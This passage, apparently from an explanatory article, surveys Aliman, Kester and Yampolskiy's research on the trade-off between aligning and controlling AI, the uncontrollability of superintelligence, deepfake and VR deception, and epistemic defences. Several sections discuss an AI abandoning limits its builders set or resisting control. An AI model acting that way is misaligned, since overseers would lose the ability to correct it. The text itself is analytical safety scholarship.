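The conclusion leaves some room for optimism, because a Type II system might understand people well enough to develop new values with them, a process Aliman and colleagues call mutual value alignment. People would give up control of such a system, which would be more like a fellow citizen. With a Type I system, they would keep control but have to supply the moral understanding themselves.

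### Does the argument work?

The definitions establish step 1 and most of step 2, but the other steps need separate support. Step 5 depends on what alignment means. If it means acting in line with human values, a machine can partly do so without any understanding. A speed limiter, for example, keeps a car under the speed limit without understanding why speeding is dangerous. Aliman and Kester designed ethical goal functions to give machines values they can use without understanding them.

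Step 5 therefore needs a more demanding kind of alignment, in which the system also handles cases its designers never considered well. A written function may well fail in such cases, since it responds to a new kind of harm only if one of its factors happens to measure it. But it doesn't follow that conscious understanding is the only remedy. A system might learn from many examples to predict people's moral verdicts on new cases, or recognise that a case is unusual and ask someone.

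Popper's point doesn't fully support step 4. Nobody can predict a mathematician's next theorem, but her colleagues can be fairly sure that she won't hurt anyone to get it published. Control often requires only limits of this kind, not a forecast of every action. But a Type II system could create moral knowledge too. A person who hears a new argument about animals may give up meat. A machine that could change its values in the same way might abandon a limit its builders relied on.

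Aliman and colleagues also offer a reason for giving up control of a Type II system that does not depend on prediction. They hold that such a system would deserve rights similar to a human being's, which would rule out slavery. Full control would then be wrong even if engineers could achieve it. This argument depends on the system's moral status, so someone who doubts that the machine feels anything can reject it and still accept the argument from Popper.

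Type I systems are not all predictable either, and one can be both badly aligned and hard to control. Aliman and colleagues say only that people *can* make such a system "comparatively easily controllable", and a program that plays noughts and crosses is enough to show that some are. More capable ones have surprised their makers. The *Observatory* paper lists facial recognition that failed when people started wearing masks during the pandemic, language software that gave its usual answers to nonsensical questions, and successful attacks on autonomous vehicles.

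The argument compares two types of system, an obedient tool and an independent mind. It doesn't show a gradual trade-off in which improving a tool's alignment makes the tool less controllable. A self-driving car that gets better at recognising pedestrians, for example, becomes safer for them and also easier to direct.

### Yampolskiy's stronger conclusion

Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, describes a sliding scale of control. He imagines a passenger who tells a self-driving car, "Please stop the car!" Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway. Under implicit control, it pulls over at the first safe place. Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to the next rest stop. Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for an order and takes the passenger to the gym because a workout would be good for them.

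As the car takes over more of the judgement, the passenger's words determine less of what happens. But the passenger loses almost nothing in moving from explicit to implicit control, because hardly anybody who asks a car to stop wants to be hit from behind. Control and alignment begin to conflict when the car has to guess what the passenger wants. Even then, it could ask whether to stop here or at the next rest stop, which would improve its guess and leave the passenger in charge.

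Yampolskiy argues that no point on the scale offers complete safety and complete control. His argument against explicit control uses the order "Disobey!", which a machine can neither obey nor disobey without contradiction. This proves that no machine can carry out every possible order, but a car that ignored a contradictory order would pose little danger. His more serious argument is against delegated control. A superintelligence that acted on what people would want if they were wiser might serve values that today's people reject, so in effect it would not be serving them. He treats implicit and aligned control as compromises that guarantee neither safety nor control.

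Yampolskiy also draws on the Utrecht work, in which Aliman and Kester used Ashby's cybernetics to argue that a goal function must be a model of human ethical intuitions. He points out that people must also control machines. If a good controller needs a model of what it controls, people would need a model of a superintelligence, and he thinks they cannot have one. He adds that a superintelligence would have to be a general creator of knowledge to cope with the variety of the real world, and that nobody can limit what such a creator will come up with.

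Yampolskiy disagrees here with *Error-correction for AI safety*, which he co-wrote. That paper allows for a superintelligence that is only Type I, which people might control with a goal function. If he is right that a superintelligence must create knowledge in general, such a system cannot exist. Neither paper settles whether a machine could outperform people at most tasks without creating explanations.

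Yampolskiy also argues that even if a controllable design exists, AI developers may not choose it. He notes that a leading machine learning conference can draw more than 10,000 people and its safety workshop about 100, which makes safety researchers roughly 1% of the field. If each were ten times as productive as other researchers in the field, they would do about 9% of the work. He therefore puts the chance that the first general AI is designed for safety from the start at 9% at most. Workshop attendance is a poor guide to who will build such a system, since safety-minded researchers may attend other sessions and a single company's policy could matter more than thousands of attendees.

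The two positions also differ on what to do about a machine that nobody controls. Yampolskiy argues that humanity is "either protected or respected, but not both", and that partial safety is not enough when the risk is extinction. Aliman and colleagues think that people could live with uncontrolled Type II systems much as they live with one another. But people keep each other in check partly because they have similar power, so the comparison is less encouraging for a far more capable machine, which would have to want to cooperate.

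Aliman, Kester and Yampolskiy named these long-term directions "artificial stupidity" and "eternal creativity" in the *Observatory* paper. Artificial stupidity means deliberately limiting a machine's abilities, for example to a human level. Eternal creativity relies on people, and perhaps Type II machines, continually producing new knowledge to deal with new dangers. The three authors found that supporters of both could agree on many short-term measures.

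### The dissertation

Aliman sided with creativity in the thesis, *Hybrid Cognitive-Affective Strategies for AI Safety*, whose summary ends with the claim that "the price of security is eternal creativity". Utrecht University describes the work as theoretical and analytical. The strategies are "hybrid" because Aliman studies machines together with the people who use, build and attack them. They are "cognitive-affective" because, in Aliman's view, human thinking always involves feeling, so anyone who designs a safety method that treats people as pure reasoners will misjudge them.

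The thesis contains ten groups of strategies, which fall into three broad areas.

| Area | Strategies |
|---|---|
| Institutions | International goals; education and research on both types of system; the socio-technological feedback loop; the division of responsibilities |
| Human values | Emotional, social and agent-patient information; virtual reality; augmented utilitarianism and ethical goal functions |
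| Technology and research | Security measures, including tests that attack a system's ethics; AI self-awareness; research on increasing creativity |

Most of these come from the joint papers, and Aliman wanted them together because of the paradox. A Type I system needs values from outside, so somebody has to write, check and correct them for as long as the system is in use. For the security tests, Aliman proposed a "digital security playground" where friendly hackers would attack AI systems and publish what they found.

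Aliman works out the control of Type I systems in detail for self-driving cars. They suit the approach well because a car does not need to develop new values with its passengers, and the public can reasonably demand that it behave predictably. Society can settle the remaining trade-offs, such as speed against safety, before the car is on the road.

Other researchers have since applied these ideas to self-driving vehicles. Reed and co-authors proposed in 2021 that such vehicles be required to follow Aliman and Kester's ethical goal functions, as described in Reed Mobility's *Ethical Roads* (2023). They argued that a car trained on road scenarios lacks the social skills that human drivers bring to the same scenes. *Addressing ethical challenges in automated vehicles* (2024) combines learned components with an explicit goal function and sets out a method for asking people which moral factors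 the function should include, then refining it in rounds. Gros (2026) based a Utrecht dissertation, *Towards Societally Aligned Decision-Making for Automated Vehicles*, on augmented utilitarianism. Werkhoven and Kester were among the supervisors, so the group that started this work is still closely involved.

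## What did Aliman work on after the doctorate? Virtual reality, deepfakes and the limits of AI knowledge

Malicious design, which the 2020 risk taxonomy had put at the top of its list, became Aliman's main subject after the doctorate. In 2019, Aliman and Kester had wanted to use virtual reality to find out what people value. From December 2020, they also asked how someone could use it to deceive people.

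### Fake worlds

In *Malicious Design in AIVR, Falsehood and Cybersecurity-oriented Immersive Defenses* (2020), a peer-reviewed paper for the AIVR conference, Aliman and Kester consider immersive journalism, where the viewer puts on a headset and stands inside a news story. A propagandist could use AI to build such a story about something that never happened. Aliman and Kester call this immersive falsehood, meaning a fake immersive world built deliberately for malicious ends.

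Aliman and Kester propose finding defences through "design fictions", in which experts invent a future attack as a story or VR scene, specify what the attacker wants, knows and can do, and then work out how to respond. They see no cure-all and expect to keep updating the defences.

The same month, Aliman and Kester (2020) discussed in *Facing Immersive “Post-Truth” in AIVR?* whether such fakes could push society into a "post-truth" era. The VR researcher Mel Slater and colleagues had warned that extended reality could "decouple sensory experience from ground truth". Aliman and Kester replied that the senses had never supplied ground truth.

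They draw on psychology for this. Feelings affect what people perceive and make the result seem like a plain view of the world, so a nervous walker may hear footsteps in rustling leaves. Concepts shape perception too. Pluto exists whatever anybody thinks of it, but whether it is a planet depends on how astronomers classify it, which has changed. On this account, even ordinary waking experience is a kind of virtual reality that the brain builds to steer the body, and a headset adds another layer. Fake worlds therefore cannot take away people's direct access to the truth, since they never had it.

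That is correct but incomplete, because indirect access can be better or worse. A thermometer measures temperature only indirectly, but it is still a problem if someone has rigged it.

### Can fakes stop people from finding errors?

Aliman and Kester's second argument comes from Popper. A black swan counts against the claim that all swans are white, but no number of white swans proves it. If observations never prove a theory, science has no such proof for fake observations to destroy.

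An attacker could still fake the black swan, or persuade people that a real one was fake. Aliman and Kester take this problem more seriously. They answer that refutation was never conclusive either, because every test relies on background assumptions, such as that the instruments work and that colleagues report their results honestly. Immersive falsehood would add more false assumptions and slow the correction of errors. They call this difference "a matter of degree, rather than a matter of kind".

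They contrast this with the Bayesian view, on which evidence makes a claim more or less probable and deepfakes make recordings less informative. An example with invented numbers illustrates the Bayesian concern. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an alleged event happened. If it happened, there is a 90% chance that a video of it exists, and if it did not, there is a 1% chance that a convincing fake exists. Somebody who sees a video should then put the probability of the event at 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.009), or about 91%. If fakes become so easy to make that the 1% rises to 30%, that probability falls to 25%.

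Aliman and Kester accept that history and forensics are more exposed than physics, because a physicist can repeat an experiment but a court usually cannot repeat an event. They also accept that the technology could badly distort "social reality", the part of life that rests on shared conventions, and with it some democratic processes. A delay in correcting errors can do permanent damage there, since an election result still stands if voters learn a week later that a video was fake.

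### Four defences for the viewer

Some fakes will get past laws and detection software, so Aliman and Kester suggest ways to help people who have already seen one without knowing it:

- The headset could show viewers their own physical arousal while they watch the news, as a prompt to be more critical.
- Viewers could train on a mixture of real news scenes and plausible fakes.
- They could live through a scenario in which doubts about fakes, or a false memory, lead to disaster. Reminders of death might make them more careful.
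- Social media and virtual meeting places could reward criticism, with bots drawing attention to it, so that the usual pressure to agree with one's group became pressure to think.

The first defence measures emotion, but a true report of a massacre should also raise the pulse. The second could leave people remembering the fakes, since VR, according to the paper, is good at producing lasting memories. The fourth depends on who runs the bots. Aliman and Kester present all of these defences as future work and report no trials.

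### Learning from real incidents

Aliman, Kester and Yampolskiy applied the same security mindset to AI in general in their *Observatory* paper, published in the journal *Philosophies* in January 2021. They searched the web for AI incidents reported between 2018 and 2020, sorted them by cause and timing, and grouped them into fifteen clusters, ranging from fraud to biased software.

Next, one team tried to think of a plausible version of each incident in which somebody died. On their five-point scale of harm, 4 meant lethal and 5 meant a threat to humanity's existence. The team dropped any incident if it couldn't think of a version scoring at least 4 within a set time. Eight clusters were left. A second team wrote short scenarios for each cluster without seeing the first team's ideas, so that those ideas wouldn't narrow its imagination. The teams then combined the two sets.

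The sieve's results depend heavily on who does the imagining. It removed all five clusters of design mistakes, even though one included inaccurate medical diagnosis and a fatal misdiagnosis is easy to imagine. The paper offers the exercise as an illustration and recommends a more systematic search for a real observatory.

One surviving cluster, which Aliman and colleagues call automated disconcertion, requires no attacker. Once people know that deepfakes exist, they start to doubt genuine recordings. In Gabon, a false belief that an official video of the president was a deepfake contributed to a failed military coup.

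Many of their proposals are low-tech. After a fraudster imitated a chief executive's voice and obtained about $243,000, they suggested that colleagues agree on private phrases offline and change them regularly, so that an impostor asking for money would fail a check question. For people defamed by deepfakes, they propose emergency hotlines and temporary shelters with specialist staff. Journalists could keep a shared public list of recordings already exposed as fake. For medical and other critical AI, they want deployment in phases, as with vaccines, and a human team ready to step in when the system meets conditions missing from its training data.

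### Attacks on science

The *Observatory* paper also warned that AI-generated research could deceive scientists. Aliman and Kester developed this concern in *Epistemic defenses against scientific and empirical adversarial AI attacks* (2021), a peer-reviewed workshop paper. They discuss artificial data that misleads security engineers and artificial text that manipulates scientific writing, both of which were technically possible at the time but not yet common.

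Aliman and Kester recommend combining three strategies, though they say the approach has caveats. In an "explanation-anchored" defence, researchers judge a result by whether it belongs to a good explanation of the world, instead of by how much data supports it. In a "trust-disentangled" defence, they avoid basing that judgement on trust in the source. In an "adversarial" defence, they attack their own assumptions before somebody else does.

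The first strategy would help reviewers reject a fake study that claims a drug works without explaining how. But plenty of sound medicine started with an effect that nobody could explain, and a strict reviewer would reject those findings too. The strategy is even weaker against a lie about a single fact. Even with a good theory of intrusions, an engineer needs an accurate log to find out whether intruders entered a network last night.

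### Epistemic security and a game based on magic

By 2022 Aliman and Kester were describing all this as a matter of epistemic security, the protection of a society's ability to gain and check knowledge. In *VR, Deepfakes and Epistemic Security* (2022), another AIVR paper, they set out two lines of research. One uses VR to train people with deepfakes, and the other uses AI to make people more inventive in foreseeing attacks. Their example is deepfake text, which they thought people underestimated compared with fake video.

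The second line relies on Aliman's concept of the cyborgnet, a unit that combines at least one being that can consciously create and understand explanations with at least one thing that cannot. A scientist using a language model is a cyborgnet, and so is anyone using a stone tool or speaking a language. Aliman defines the term this broadly to treat AI as one more tool in a long series, with a person in charge of judging what it produces.

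Aliman and Kester designed a training game along these lines in *AI-Related Misdirection Awareness In AIVR*. The paper has a conference layout but appears to be a preprint, since their later reference list dates it to 2023 and gives the place of publication as PhilPapers, an online philosophy archive. They start from research on stage magic, which sorts tricks by whether they mislead perception, memory or reasoning. AI characters in the game would use all three kinds.

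The first level updates Alan Turing's imitation game. In Turing's version, a questioner who cannot see the players tries to tell a man from a woman, and then a machine takes the man's place. Aliman and Kester expect AI to do well at this level because it only requires imitation.

The second level has two virtual rooms with three characters in each. In one room a human scientist works with two AI assistants. In the other, an AI character plays the scientist, perhaps one trained on that scientist's past writings. The player has to find the real scientist, who can help by coming up with something so new that imitation could not have produced it.

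The scientist must have an original idea on the spot, and the player must recognise it as original and not merely odd. Both tasks are very difficult. Aliman wrote a year later that such ideas take an unpredictably long time to come, which makes them a poor fit for a real-time game. The design was untested when the paper was written.

### Independent writing and the 2026 website

The publication status of Aliman's work varies more after 2021. Utrecht University marks the 2025 chapter on extended reality (XR), by Kester, Bart Wernaart and Aliman, as peer-reviewed. The chapter extends the "moral programming" of the 2022 book to XR and discusses what designers can learn from experience with AI. The university lists *Responsible AI Control* (March 2024) as a conference paper but does not mark it as peer-reviewed. It lists *Acentric Intelligence*, *Science in the Age of Algorithmic Chrysopoeia?*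 and *The Deepfake Universe Apocalypse?*, all from 2024, as unpublished.

The two books, *Cyborgnetics* (2021) and *Self-Gluing Light Words* (2022), came out in limited editions. Aliman self-published the first, and its subtitle, *The Type I vs. Type II Split*, refers to the division from Aliman's doctoral years.

In 2026 Aliman's website was described on the site as a "retrofuturistic archive" that included a "past cyborgnetic monologue about the epistemic future". *Acentric Intelligence* closes by announcing the end of such a monologue and says it was written purely for self-education. It would be unfair to read these texts as finished journal articles, but they contain Aliman's fullest explanation of what AI can and cannot know.

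### What Aliman thinks an algorithm can know

Aliman (2024), in *Acentric Intelligence*, divides knowledge into four kinds, with names borrowed from physics.

| Aliman's term | Meaning | What an algorithm can do |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic matter | The best current theories and the known open questions | Repeat it quickly and reliably |
| Epistemic dark matter | New information that fits current knowledge but is still hidden | Find it faster than people, often less reliably |
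| Epistemic dark energy | New information that conflicts with current knowledge but explains nothing | Generate it faster than people, often less reliably |
| Epistemic tunnelling | A leap to a new paradigm with better explanations | Nothing |

Aliman thinks enthusiasts overestimate algorithms in the last row and sceptics underestimate them in the middle two. People can make the leap, but nobody can predict when.

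Aliman's later position goes further than the doctoral work. In 2020, Aliman and colleagues held that Type II machines did not exist but might one day, and discussed what rights they should have. By 2024, Aliman held that no algorithm could ever be a general intelligence. Aliman still considered a non-algorithmic artificial mind possible, but thought that creating one openly and reliably would be at least as hard as building a new universe.

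In *Science in the Age of Algorithmic Chrysopoeia?*, Aliman and Kester set out what would change their minds. ("Chrysopoeia" is the alchemists' word for making gold.) The machine must be compared with the whole of humanity, not with an average worker. Somebody must explain openly how it was built and why intelligence, creativity and consciousness are algorithmic after all. The machine must also make several leaps in a row, each of a kind that would raise a civilisation to a higher level. They take these levels from the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, where the Kardashev scale ranks civilisations by how much power they can use. One example of a leap is a workable explanation of how to make a universe in a laboratory.

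No human being has passed this test. Aliman defends treating people and algorithms differently by arguing that people may choose not to take part, which doesn't show that they would fail, while an algorithm has no free choice and must perform. This argument assumes part of what is in dispute. The demand for an explanation is also very strict. A machine could produce one great theory after another and still fail because its builders did not understand it.

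Aliman and Kester add that nobody could control a superintelligence if one existed. They ask how a civilisation producing about 10¹³ watts could control an entity that uses 10⁴⁶. But control does not generally require matching power, since one operator can shut the gates of a dam. The harder question is whether people could outwit a superintelligence that resisted control, and comparing power use does not help answer it.

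The practical advice holds despite these objections. Because algorithms are fast and sometimes unreliable, Aliman wants at least one person to check the output in every safety-critical loop, and she regards over-reliance on algorithms as one of the biggest existential risks. Even someone who thinks machines will eventually make every kind of discovery could agree with that today.

### Testing the Type I claim

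In 2021 Aliman and colleagues wrote that "obviously" all existing AI was Type I and lacked consciousness. AI has changed a great deal since then, so the claim needs testing again. One test case could be a model that settles an old mathematical question with a new proof, every step of which computer proof checkers accept.

Aliman's scheme could account for this result. The question was already known and the answer follows from accepted mathematics, so it would count as dark matter that an algorithm uncovered. But every theorem follows from accepted axioms. If that is enough to make a result dark matter, no proof could count as a leap, however original, and mathematics cannot test the claim. The result would be harder to reconcile with the idea that algorithms trade reliability for speed, because other algorithms checked the work.

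It would also be relevant to explanation. A proof gives reasons that help people see why the answer is what it is. To test whether the model grasped those reasons, mathematicians could change an assumption and ask it which step then fails. Good answers to many unfamiliar questions of this kind would be evidence that the model can work with an explanation as well as produce one.

Aliman's position would look stronger if two models tried to invent a new method for training AI systems and both did much worse than a human researcher who had already found one.

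But by Popper's reasoning about swans, failures by two models cannot establish that no algorithm will succeed. The task would also measure only how well a method works. Success would not prove understanding, because an engineer can stumble on a method that works without being able to explain it. Most human researchers did not invent the method either.

Neither kind of result can show whether a system meets the "consciously" condition in the definition of Type II. A proof reads the same whether or not its author experienced anything while finding it. Aliman and colleagues rule out an author without experiences because they link thoughts about what might have been to feeling, and feeling to consciousness. Someone who accepts that theory could take the proof as a sign that the model is conscious, or could assume that the model is not conscious and conclude that the proof is not a real explanation.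 Choosing between these readings requires independent evidence about which systems have experiences, and better scores in mathematics or engineering do not provide it.
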